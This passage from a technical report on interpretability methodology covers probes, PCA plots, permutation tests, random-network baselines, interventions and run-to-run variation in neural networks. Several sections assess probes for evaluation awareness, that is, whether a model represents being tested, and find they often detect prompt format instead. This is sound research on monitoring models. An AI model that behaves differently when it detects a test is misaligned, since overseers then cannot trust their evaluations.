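Olah and Jermyn also warn that numbers can be misleading. They cite Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that, like the dinosaur and the cloud, look different but have almost the same summary statistics. They also give an example from Anthropic's work on dictionary learning, the method behind sparse autoencoders. Summary statistics made a change to the training method look promising, but the researchers found that these statistics were misleading when they inspected the learned features.

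Statistical significance can mislead in a similar way in large datasets. One of Cook's examples compares how efficiently Seattle's airport operates in 36 wind directions, using nearly half a million flights. The difference between the best and worst directions had a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵. But 31 of the other 34 directions also showed significant differences, so the tests did little to identify which differences mattered or what pattern they formed. A plot showed that the airport worked best in winds from the east to southeast and worst in winds from the west.

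These are good arguments against relying on a probe score alone. A probe can reach a high AUROC by detecting the length of a statement, and readers could not tell this from the score. But the argument against summaries also applies to PCA plots, which reduce thousands of numbers per input to two. Olah and Jermyn themselves say it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research.

Reading the inputs behind the points is more informative. In the experiment with random words, a plot coloured by answer could show two clusters without explaining them, but a viewer who read a few prompts from each would see that one group ended in "Banana" and the other in "Shed".

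## Testing for encoded structure in one trained model

A researcher with one trained model and labelled inputs can test for encoded structure without a plot. The usual method is to train a linear probe on the activations and compare its held-out score with the scores of probes trained on shuffled labels. This comparison is the numerical counterpart of the lineup protocol. Like a lineup, it can show that the activations are related to the labels but not why, so it needs further controls.

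### The probe procedure

1. Choose the labels, layer, token position and score in advance. If the layer has to come from a search, run the search on the training data only.
2. Split the data by source. All examples with a common origin, such as several versions of one statement, go on the same side of the split.
3. Compute each dimension's mean and standard deviation on the training data, and use them to rescale both sides.
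4. Fit the weights w and offset b by minimising Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖², where the label yᵢ is +1 or −1. The last term is the regularisation. It penalises large weights, which makes the probe less sensitive to accidents of the training set.
5. Score the probe on the held-out data. In five-fold cross-validation, each fifth of the sources serves once as the held-out part, and the result is the average of the five scores.
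6. Shuffle the labels and repeat everything, including any search over layers. Do this B times.
7. Compute the p-value:

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

Splitting by source matters most when each source supplies several examples. Suppose a dataset has 100 facts, each in four paraphrases with the same label. If 80% of the sentences are randomly assigned to the training set, more than 99% of the held-out sentences will have a paraphrase there. A probe could then score well by recognising each fact and repeating its label, even if the 100 labels were random. A shuffled-label control exposes this problem only if it moves labels between whole facts, so that all four paraphrases of a fact still share a label.

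*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this p-value for tests of interpretability methods. Adding 1 to both counts keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level for any B. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), or about 0.048 for 20 shuffles and 0.0099 for 100. Every shuffle uses the same activations, so even a tiny p-value applies only to this model, not to others trained the same way.

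### Why training accuracy means nothing

A linear probe with enough dimensions can fit any labels. For example, if three points in a plane, at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), have binary labels y₁, y₂ and y₃, then the probe w·x + b with b = y₁ and w = (y₂ − y₁, y₃ − y₁) fits them exactly for all eight possible labellings. A linear probe can likewise fit any labels on d + 1 points in d dimensions, unless the points all lie in a flat subspace of fewer than d dimensions.

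With more points, some labellings become impossible. The fraction of labellings of n points that a flat boundary can separate is

(2/2ⁿ) Σ (from k = 0 to d) C(n − 1, k)

For four points in a plane, this gives 14 of 16 labellings, and the two exceptions are the XOR patterns. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear boundary can separate every labelling of 4,097 points, more than 98% of those of 8,000, half of those of 8,194 and about 1% of those of 8,400. Most probing datasets are far smaller than this, so a linear probe would reach perfect training accuracy even on random labels.

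Similarly, whole networks such as large image classifiers can fit randomly labelled images without error but do no better than guessing on new ones, as Doimo (2025) notes in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*.

### A permutation test for eigenvalues

Without labels, a researcher can still use a form of parallel analysis to test whether PC1 has more variance than chance would give it. The researcher shuffles each dimension's values across the inputs, independently of the other dimensions, which keeps every dimension's variance but destroys the relations between dimensions. They then rerun PCA on many such shuffles and compare each real eigenvalue with the shuffled eigenvalues of the same rank. The p-value formula is the same.

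The comparison is necessary because PCA finds large eigenvalues in pure noise when there are few inputs. If n inputs have independent noise of variance σ² in each of d dimensions, the largest eigenvalue is about σ²(1 + √(d/n))². With 400 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, that is 17.6σ², although the true variance is σ² in every direction.

The four invented inputs from the start of the report fail this test. Their first eigenvalue was 25, but at least 10 of the 24 ways to shuffle the second coordinate against the first give a first eigenvalue at least as large.

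A significant component may reflect prompt length or anything else that makes dimensions vary together. The test can also miss structure in three ways:

- Shuffling preserves the variance of each dimension. If a massive activation occupies a single dimension, PC1 can have 97% of the variance in both the real and the shuffled data, so the test finds nothing. The same applies to a class difference in a single dimension.
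- The two coordinates of a ring are uncorrelated, so its eigenvalues look like those of shuffled data.
- A class difference spread over many dimensions has to be large. In the noise example, two equal classes raise the first eigenvalue noticeably only if d′²/4 exceeds √(d/n), which requires a d′ of about 3.6. At a d′ of 3, the test would usually find nothing, but a probe that used the difference between the class means as its direction would classify about 74% of new inputs correctly.

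Doimo's thesis uses another approach that needs neither labels nor a plot. It estimates how densely the points are packed around each input and looks for peaks too pronounced to be chance. ResNet152, an image classifier, had one peak at layer 34 and two at layer 97, one for animals and one for objects. Peaks for the final classes appeared around layer 140.

### Perfect accuracy without evidence of reasoning

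A probe can pass the permutation test for an uninteresting reason. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined whether Qwen3 14B represents three kinds of reasoning differently: deduction from rules, induction from examples, and abduction (choosing the best explanation). They trained probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt, using 250 problems of each kind.

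At layer 32 of 40, the probes were 100% accurate in five-fold cross-validation. A permutation test with 5,000 shuffles gave p < 0.0002, the lowest value possible with that many shuffles. A plot made with UMAP, a nonlinear method similar to t-SNE, showed three cleanly separated clusters.

However, each kind of problem came from a different benchmark. The deductive problems had a passage and four options, the inductive ones were science questions with four options, and the abductive ones had two observations and two options. A probe that identified only the benchmark would get the same perfect score. The number of options alone is enough to classify two-thirds of the problems correctly (all the abductive ones and half of the rest), although the paper reports only 33.3% for a classifier that used it. The permutation test correctly rejected the hypothesis that the labels were unrelated to the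 activations, but there was no reason to expect them to be unrelated.

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that format explains the entire separation. In their main test, they used regression to remove the part of the activations that could be predicted from the benchmark, the number of options and the response length. The probes' accuracy then fell to about 33.5%, which is chance. But the benchmark and the kind of reasoning are the same label here, so this regression removes nearly all of the difference between the class means, leaving a linear probe almost nothing to use. Accuracy would have fallen even if the model represented kinds of reasoning. They acknowledge that the method may remove genuine signal.

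Their other two tests don't have this flaw, but they are less decisive. When the researchers matched the model's written reasoning to descriptions of the three kinds, the closest description was the intended one for 42.5% of problems. This is modestly above the 33.3% expected by chance, but with 750 problems the difference is about five standard errors. They also pushed the activations from one class mean towards another while the model attempted problems it had previously got wrong. This corrected 40% of them, compared with 31.7% for pushes in random directions, but the test used at most 15 problems and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.286).

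The study therefore shows that this common design cannot distinguish reasoning from format. The study provides weaker evidence that the model lacks separate representations of the three kinds.

### Text baselines and matched formats

Format is a problem for any probe, because a probe can use any feature that correlates with the label. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) showed this with activations that did not contain the concept the probes were trained to detect. Probe accuracy was about 50% when the concept was uncorrelated with a feature the activations did contain, and it rose as the correlation increased.

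One simple control is to train a classifier on the text of the prompts instead of the activations. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model saw benchmark questions in training, requires this control along with randomised labels. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) applied it to a dataset for studying evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model represents that someone is testing it. A classifier based on word counts distinguished test prompts from real user requests with an AUROC of 0.993, using cues such as "choice" in tests and "write" in requests. A high probe score on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a model recognises tests.

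Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, broke the link between format and label by collecting four groups of prompts, one for each combination of purpose (test or ordinary use) and format (benchmark or conversational). Devbunova trained a standard probe only on benchmark questions and conversational user requests, as in earlier work, and a paired probe on all four groups. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests, at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B.

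| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to detect the benchmark layout rather than a formal tone. It still classified almost all the user requests as ordinary use after they were rewritten in formal prose without that layout.

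The paired probe's success is harder to interpret, because the probe may have learned to recognise the groups instead of their purpose. Each group had its own source or had gone through a rewriting model. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a flat boundary can nearly always separate any two of four compact groups from the other two, whatever the labels mean. A test on prompts from a new source would help settle this.

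*What are They Thinking?* (2026) reduces such cues by generating examples in pairs, with a new template for each pair. Because one language model wrote all the examples from the same instructions, they may still share a style that real text lacks.

Transfer tests can also show how much a direction depends on its training prompts. Noël computed directions for evaluation awareness by subtracting the average activation under a prompt describing ordinary use from the average under a prompt announcing a test. Two such directions computed from different tasks with the same wording were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995. When the wording varied and the tasks stayed the same, the average cosine was only 0.37. A direction can therefore be stable on held-out examples of one prompt without representing the general concept.

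### Control labels

A probe can score well on held-out data by memorisation if the same items appear in both the training and test sets. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this with probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these control labels only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the control labels.

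On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real part-of-speech labels and 71.2% on the control labels, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Its high accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about ELMo, because the network could learn arbitrary labels almost as well. Restricting the network to 10 hidden units lowered its control accuracy to 80.6% and left its real accuracy at 97.2%. Dropout, the most popular remedy at the time, did not reliably help.

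Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes on ELMo's second layer were slightly less accurate than those on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but they had higher selectivity, at 31.4. The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may come from how easily a probe can identify the word there.

Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that it is less clear how to apply control labels to properties of whole sentences. If every statement appears only once, the probe has no repeated item to memorise, so the ordinary permutation test serves much the same purpose as control labels.

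Control labels are still useful when the score involves a search. Noël recomputed published evaluation-awareness scores, each the largest distance of the AUROC from 0.5 across all layers. Taking the maximum inflates the score even for a meaningless direction. When Noël randomly reversed the labels within each pair of prompts used to build the direction, the scores were 70% to 116% of the published ones. For Qwen2.5 7B, the published score was 0.190, while the meaningless directions averaged 0.220 or 0.203, depending on the prompt layout.

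### Untrained networks

A test with shuffled labels can show whether the activations contain information about a class. It can't show whether the network learned to represent that class, because a network with random weights also passes on much of the information in its input. Researchers can check whether learning made a difference by repeating the whole analysis on the same architecture with new random weights.

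*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The researchers first ran 300 film reviews through a randomly initialised BERT language model and found individual principal components that correlated with whether a review was positive (p < 0.05). They deliberately did not correct for testing many components, and they expected the correlations to disappear if they did.

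A correction does not solve the problem in their larger experiments, which compared trained models with 100 randomised versions:

- Probes for positive and negative reviews beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but at no layer were they significantly better than probes on the randomised networks.
- Probes for parts of speech were significantly better only in the middle layers.
- For the latitude and longitude of places, the token embeddings of Pythia 160M already explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers on top of them reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers slightly improved it. In the final layers the trained model was clearly better than the randomised ones.

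A layer that fails this comparison may still encode the class, but the probe provides no evidence that training improved the encoding beyond what the input and architecture supply.

The same difficulty arises with sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature from texts that activated it, then used the explanation to predict where else the feature was active. The AUROC of those predictions is a common measure of how interpretable the features are.

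For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, though the gap was larger for the smallest models. In another control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. The measure can therefore detect when the input lacks structure, but it doesn't reliably distinguish a trained model from a random one.

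The features still differed between the trained and random models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models this spread increased with depth, as one would expect if later features were more abstract. In the random models, features mostly responded to one or a few tokens. Such features are easy to explain accurately, which may be why the scores were so high. The researchers stress that autoencoders may well find learned features in trained models, but that the average score does not prove it.

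### Features of the activations and features of the model

Even after these controls, the network may not use an encoded class in its computation. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found in synthetic tests that probes could recover a property with high accuracy even when the network's task did not require it.

Some interpretability researchers extend this into a general objection to studying one layer's activations in isolation. They argue that PCA and sparse autoencoders are likely to find features of the activations, which describe how the data points are arranged, rather than features of the model, which later layers use.

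One of their examples is a network that receives two numbers, x and y, where the point (x, y) always lies on a complicated curve. If the network treats the numbers as independent, the curve is still visible in its activations but irrelevant to what it computes. In another example, a network represents red and blue squares and circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder tends to learn four features, one for each combination such as "red square", because then only one feature is active at a time instead of two.

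As a third example, suppose a layer uses ten units to approximate x², and the next layer uses only the weighted sum that gives x². That sum is one direction in a ten-dimensional space, and the other nine are by-products. PCA ranks directions only by variance, so it won't necessarily single out the one that matters.

One reply to the objection is that a description can be useful without matching the network's own units. People learn something from hearing that a model represents red squares, even if the model stores colour and shape separately. Proponents of the objection answer that the same defence would cover the raw activation coordinates, which contain all the information but explain nothing. This answer seems too strong, since people can understand "red square" and usually can't understand coordinate 2,017. But it does show that readability and faithfulness to the model are separate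 requirements.

Another reply suggests running PCA on gradients to fix the x² example. The gradient of the output with respect to the activations measures how much a small change in each unit would alter the output. In this example, the gradient always points along the direction that the next layer reads, so PCA finds that direction immediately. The proponents agree that the solution is to include information from later layers, gradients or weights, and they concede that their examples do not prove that studying activations alone must fail.

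### Testing use by intervention

The most direct test is to change a feature and see whether the output changes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers can then test with interventions or other methods.

For a direction v of length 1, there are three common interventions on an activation x:

- Remove the variation along v by replacing x with x − (v · (x − x̄))v, which sets the coordinate to its average.
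- Add a multiple of v to x.
- Replace the coordinate along v with its value for another input, such as a false statement in place of a true one.

The rest of the network then runs as usual. If the network uses v to represent truth, only its answers about truth should change. Pushes of equal size in random directions provide a control.

A positive result leaves some doubt about which direction the network uses. If v has a cosine of 0.6 with the direction that later layers use, a push of 10 units along v moves the activation 6 units along that direction. The output may then change as predicted even though v is only correlated with the direction the network uses. The push can also produce an unnatural activation, which can trigger a pathway the network would not normally use.

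The best direction for reading a feature can also be a poor one for changing it. Suppose that truth adds (1, 0) to an activation and topic adds (1, 1). A probe that reads truth without interference from topic has to use (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the topic vector. But adding (1, −1) to the activation adds 2 units of truth and subtracts 1 unit of topic, so an intervention along the probe's weights would change both.

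Negative results are also ambiguous, because networks often have several pathways that can produce the same behaviour. Removing a feature from one may have no effect because another compensates. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* argues that if a model performs its task equally well without a property, the task does not need that property. This holds only if the intervention has removed the information everywhere, including from nonlinear encodings and from tokens the researcher did not alter. If performance falls, the intervention may have damaged something else encoded in the same directions.

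## Why two runs of the same recipe give different plots

The tests in the last section apply to one trained model. Retraining that model with a new seed may change its PCA plot. Some changes come from arbitrary choices of axes and are unrelated to what the network encodes. Others reflect real differences in how the two networks arrange the same inputs.

### Harmless differences

The sign of each component is arbitrary, so every two-component plot has four equally correct versions: the original, its two mirror images, and the original rotated 180 degrees.

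Components with nearly equal variance can also rotate into each other. In this two-dimensional example, the covariance matrices of two runs differ by only 0.005 in each entry:

| | Covariance matrix | PC1 | PC2 | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | (1.010, 0) and (0, 1.000) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.010, 1.000 |
| Run 2 | (1.005, 0.005) and (0.005, 1.005) | (1, 1)/√2 | (1, −1)/√2 | 1.010, 1.000 |

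The eigenvalues are the same, but the components have turned by 45 degrees. If the two coordinates have variances a and c and covariance b, the angle θ between PC1 and the first axis satisfies tan 2θ = 2b/(a − c). A small covariance can therefore cause a large rotation only when the variances are close. With variances of 25 and 16, as in the four-input example, a covariance of 0.005 would turn the components by only 0.03 degrees.

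The plots can differ even without retraining. For normally distributed data, an eigenvalue estimated from n inputs has a standard error of about √(2/n) times its size, or 7% for 400 inputs. Components whose eigenvalues differ by less than that may rotate when a researcher samples new inputs for the same model.

If PC1 and PC2 rotate into each other, the plot turns but keeps its shape, whereas if PC2 and PC3 swap order, a class difference can appear or vanish. In the four-input example, PC2 had a variance of 16, and the omitted coordinate that separated true from false was ±3 after centring. Suppose that coordinate were ±3.99 in one run (variance 15.9) and ±4.01 in another (variance 16.1). The first run's plot would still show the cross and hide the classes. The second would show the true statements along the top and the false ones along the bottom, although the two networks would be almost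 identical.

The order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary too. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) explains that swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. Reordering the coordinates preserves the distances between points, so it doesn't change a PCA plot. But coordinate 17 in one run has no particular relation to coordinate 17 in another, so projecting one run's activations onto the other run's components is meaningless.

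In some transformers, rotating each token's running vector (the residual stream) leaves both the network's function and the plot unchanged. Rescaling a hidden unit, however, can change the plot even when the function stays the same. A ReLU, a common type of unit, outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged, so multiplying its incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the network's output. But it increases the variance along that unit's coordinate a hundredfold.

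### How much a rotation explains

McCann (2026) argues in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that rotation accounts for most of the difference between runs. The evidence comes partly from nine 70-million-parameter Pythia models that van der Wal and colleagues trained from different seeds. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds activations from a small number of learned features, on one model and applied it to the others. In most layers, its reconstructions were worse on average than predicting the mean activation. After McCann fitted one rotation for each pair of models at each layer, the same autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance. The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones.

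These percentages probably overstate how similar the models are. In two larger Pythia models, Delisle and Tan found that PC1 alone accounted for more than 90% of the variance, so a rotation that aligned only a few directions could explain most of it. In a much smaller network that McCann also studied, autoencoders explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations.

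A stricter test is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both models. Before the rotation, the average correlation between a feature's activity in two Pythia models was below 0.08 at every layer. The rotation raised this to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer, which is a considerable improvement but still leaves much of the difference.

### What the training goal leaves open

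A classifier only has to put each input on the correct side of its decision boundaries. Suppose a network labels an image as a cat if one coordinate is positive and as a dog if it is negative. In one run, cats are at 3 and dogs at −3 along this coordinate, and little else varies, so PC1 separates them. In another run, cats and dogs are still at 3 and −3, but differences in background and lighting spread the images widely along two other coordinates. The first two components then show background and lighting, although both networks are equally accurate. Runs can differ even more in how they represent nonlinear features, which Lampinen and colleagues showed a network can compute in several ways.

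Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, measured how far networks diverge when only their initial weights differ. They trained ten copies of an image classifier called All-CNN-C on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. All ten copies saw the same images in the same order. The researchers also trained ten copies of a second architecture, All-CNN-7, and compared the copies of each in three steps:

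1. Show every network the same 1,000 test images, 100 from each category, and record the activations at each layer.
2. For each network and layer, compute the distance between the activations for every pair of images. This table of 499,500 distances is the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM).
3. Correlate the RDMs of two networks and square the result. This gives the share of variance the RDMs have in common, which the paper calls representational consistency. Ten networks make 45 pairs, and the researchers averaged over them.

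The ten copies of All-CNN-C had nearly the same accuracy, from 84.4% to 85.9%. Their RDMs were very similar in the first layer but diverged with depth, and average consistency in the last layer was only 44%. Consistency fell less for All-CNN-7, to 71%. In ten copies of AlexNet, a larger classifier trained on a much bigger set of images, consistency was lowest in one of the later layers, at 62%, and recovered to 84% in the penultimate layer.

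The networks differed mostly in how they arranged images within a category, such as which cats were close together, and less in the distances between categories, such as cats and trucks. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the activations within each category and compared the distances between the ten averages, the last layer of All-CNN-C had a consistency of 88%. Averages of randomly chosen groups of images were less consistent, so averaging alone does not explain the high figure. When the comparison used only distances between images of the same category, consistency fell with depth about as much as it did for all pairs.

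The 44% also depends on the use of correlation distance, which is common in neuroscience but can change when the activations rotate, so part of the disagreement may be harmless. Subtracting the average activation first reduced this problem and raised consistency, but only slightly. With straight-line distance, consistency in the last layer was 74% for individual images and 95% for category averages. These figures are more relevant to PCA plots because PCA works with straight-line distances. But these distances also reflect the overall strength of the activations, which can mask finer disagreements.

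### The size of the seed effect

Mehrer and colleagues divided the training photographs into two halves with the same ten categories, then trained pairs of networks with identical initial weights on different halves. Consistency fell with depth about as much as it had when only the initial weights differed, so changing the seed had roughly the same effect as changing all the photographs. *Beware of the beginnings* (Mehrer, Kriegeskorte and Kietzmann, 2018) reported a similar result from an earlier experiment with two seeds, in which even training on different categories made consistency only somewhat lower.

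Consistency between the networks' last layers was high after the first pass through the training data, then fell as accuracy rose. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was −0.91. After about 50 passes, each network settled into a fairly stable arrangement of its own.

Mehrer and colleagues made the networks more alike by training them with 60% dropout, which raised consistency in the last layer of All-CNN-C from 44% to 65%. Consistency reached 68% when they also used dropout during testing and averaged ten RDMs per network. Dropout drew the images' representations closer to their category averages, on which the networks already agreed. But at 80% dropout, the consistency of the category averages fell from 88% to 74%, and overall consistency fell too.

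The 2018 experiment instead added random noise to the activations and tried units with a limited output range. Some combinations made the later layers almost perfectly consistent, but each setting had only two seeds. The choice of recipe can therefore reduce run-to-run variation considerably, so the 44% is not a general property of neural networks.

### Equal scores, different clusters

Two runs can have the same score for how well their clusters match known classes and still group the inputs differently. In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) trained image classifiers on images labeled only by broad category, where each category contained several narrower ones. They then clustered the activations within each broad category and scored how well the clusters matched the narrower categories.

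Three runs of VGG-16, an image classifier, had very similar scores at every layer. But when Nguyen and Kornblith compared the clusters of one run directly with those of another, they found little agreement in most layers.

This is possible because the runs can make different mistakes. Suppose two runs each put 80% of the images in the correct one of two clusters, and their mistakes are independent. They then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the images, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The clustering method may also exaggerate the disagreement. It builds clusters by repeatedly merging smaller ones, so a slight difference in the activations can change an early merge and the merges that follow.

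Nguyen and Kornblith also created broad categories by combining narrower ones at random. In the late layers of networks trained on these categories, the clusters matched the narrower categories much better and were more consistent across runs. The researchers suggest that when the images in a category have little in common, learning separate features for each kind may be the simplest strategy. The training goal would then determine more of the arrangement, leaving less to chance.

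### Language models trained from several seeds

Language models trained from different seeds differ in their predictions as well as their activations. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that such models assign to the next token. The predictions became more similar early in training, then diverged sharply, and later slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never did. Some of the variation in activations may therefore accompany differences in behaviour, especially in small models.

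Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, made a similar measurement to Mehrer's using small two-layer transformers trained on an artificial language, with ten runs for each training goal. For models that predicted the next token, the average correlation between the RDMs of two runs was 0.71 in both layers. For models that judged whether sentences were grammatical, it was 0.76 in one layer and 0.78 in the other. Squaring these correlations shows that two runs shared about 50% of their variance for the prediction models and about 60% for the grammar models.

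Yang and colleagues then compared each run's RDMs with brain scans of 102 adults learning the same language, and mapped where in the brain the two matched. For the prediction models, maps from different runs correlated at about 0.86 on average. For the grammar models, the average was only 0.11 in one layer and 0.13 in the other, although their RDMs were more consistent across runs. A conclusion from one run can therefore fail in another even when their RDMs are fairly similar. But the grammar models may have matched the brain data only weakly, which would leave their maps mostly noise.

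Bali and colleagues studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. They trained 26 variants of small GPT-like models, most of them 50 times each. They matched each head in one run with the head in the same layer of another run that distributed its attention most similarly. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity of these matches was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Choosing the best of eight candidates raises the score, so the heads in the middle layers may have less in common than 0.70 suggests.

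The residual stream was consistently more similar between runs than the heads were. This is reassuring for PCA plots, which usually show the residual stream, but Bali and colleagues used a different similarity measure for it, so the scores are not directly comparable. Switching to AdamW, a training method that handles the penalty on large weights differently, made the heads more consistent in deeper models and barely changed the quality of the models' predictions.

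Some studies find that large-scale structure varies little between runs. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) used UMAP to plot tokens by how a model's attention heads respond to them. Models trained from four seeds produced very similar overall shapes, although some parts developed differently during training. *Logic Before Language* (2026) found that the pattern of which layers resemble one another hardly changed across three seeds. But two models can share this pattern and still arrange the inputs differently within each layer.

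### Similar plots, different computations

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that networks with similar plots work in the same way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, where the network takes two numbers from 0 to 58 and outputs the remainder when their sum is divided by 59. They examined two models that differed in recipe as well as seed, one with ordinary learned attention and one with constant attention.

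In both models, the embeddings of the 59 numbers formed a circle on the first two principal components. Each number a was at angle wa, where w = 2πk/59 and k is a whole number called the frequency. Zhong and colleagues concluded that only the model with learned attention adds numbers the way people add hours on a clock face, although the plots suggest that both models do.

In their "clock" algorithm, the network adds the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates:

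cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest for the correct answer.

In their "pizza" algorithm, the network averages the two points instead. The midpoint lies inside the circle, at

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The network then doubles the midpoint's angle using absolute values, which a layer of ReLUs can compute. The score for answer c is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)). The first factor is close to zero when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, for example, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums differ. Networks can compensate by using several circles with different frequencies.

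Zhong and colleagues used tests based on these differences to tell the models apart:

| Test | Constant attention ("pizza") | Learned attention ("clock") |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the output's gradients for the two inputs | 99% | 33% |
| Spread of correct-answer scores among pairs with the same a − b, relative to the overall spread | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using only the first six components of the embeddings | 91.4% | 100% |

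The pizza algorithm treats its inputs symmetrically, and its scores depend strongly on a − b, as the constant-attention model's did. When the researchers kept one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in that model's output scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. They checked the angle-doubling step by running every possible input through it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that this check treats the layer as a black box and does not explain how it doubles the angle.

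Networks that use the same method can also produce different plots. At frequency 17, the neighbours of 0 on the circle are 7 and 52, while at frequency 3 they are 20 and 39. Two runs whose most prominent circles had these frequencies would place the numbers in different orders. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained had circular embeddings at all, and others formed lines or more complicated curves. These networks also differed in width and attention, so the 34% doesn't measure the effect of the seed alone.

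### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), that the clock and the pizza are versions of one general method rather than separate algorithms. In this method, neurons for each frequency respond to a range of answers that are close together on that frequency's circle. Combining several frequencies singles out the correct answer, where the ranges overlap. The researchers allow that networks can carry out this method with different low-level circuits.

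In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the two original models and ran PCA on the inputs to the neurons just after attention, one frequency at a time. The clock algorithm should produce a circle at this stage, because every pair with the same sum should land on the same point. The pizza algorithm should produce a filled disc of midpoints. Both models produced a disc, with more than 99% of the variance in two components. In hundreds of newly trained networks, the pairs that activated neurons most strongly also had nearly the same distribution for both kinds of attention.

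The researchers also tested a network that receives the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them. Its activations formed a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface, with about 25% of the variance in each of four components. A two-component plot would have left out about half the variance. The researchers regard the disc as a flattened version of this torus and conclude that all these networks use the same family of shapes.

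The original account of the learned-attention model predicted a circle at that stage, so the disc is good evidence against it. But similar plots, whether circles or discs, don't prove that two models perform the same computation. The models still differ in how much their scores depend on a − b, so the dispute is partly about how much two networks can differ and still count as using the same algorithm.

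## When run-to-run variation is as large as the effect

Two models trained by the same recipe would have different activations, so when a fine-tuned model differs from one trained another way, the cause may be the training method or just variation between runs. In the image classifiers that Mehrer and colleagues trained, changing the random seed changed the activations about as much as using a new set of training photographs. To interpret a difference between two conditions, a researcher therefore needs to know how much reruns of one recipe differ from each other. Running more examples through the same two models can't measure that variation.

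### Which differences cancel

Let y be one number measured for one input, such as the position of its activation along a fixed direction. For several runs of one recipe and inputs from several classes,

y = overall average + class effect + run effect + class-by-run interaction + example noise

The run effect shifts all of a run's activations by the same amount. The interaction is the extra shift of one class in one run, and the example noise is whatever remains. Here are some invented averages for true and false statements in four runs, two from each of two conditions:

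| Run | Condition | True | False | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 12.1 | 10.0 | 2.1 |
| 2 | A | 5.0 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 3 | B | 9.2 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | B | 15.1 | 12.9 | 2.2 |

Comparing true and false statements within a run cancels the large run effects, and the difference is always about 2. The run effects remain in comparisons between conditions, so someone with only runs 1 and 3 would conclude that condition A produces higher values, and someone with only runs 2 and 4 would conclude the opposite.

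The interaction makes the difference vary between 1.9 and 2.2. It is part of what is being measured if the claim is about one trained model, but if the claim is about the recipe, it is noise that only more runs can reduce. Hu and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning widens the gap between right and wrong answers. That question compares differences, so a run's overall offset cancels but the interaction doesn't.

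### Counting runs instead of examples

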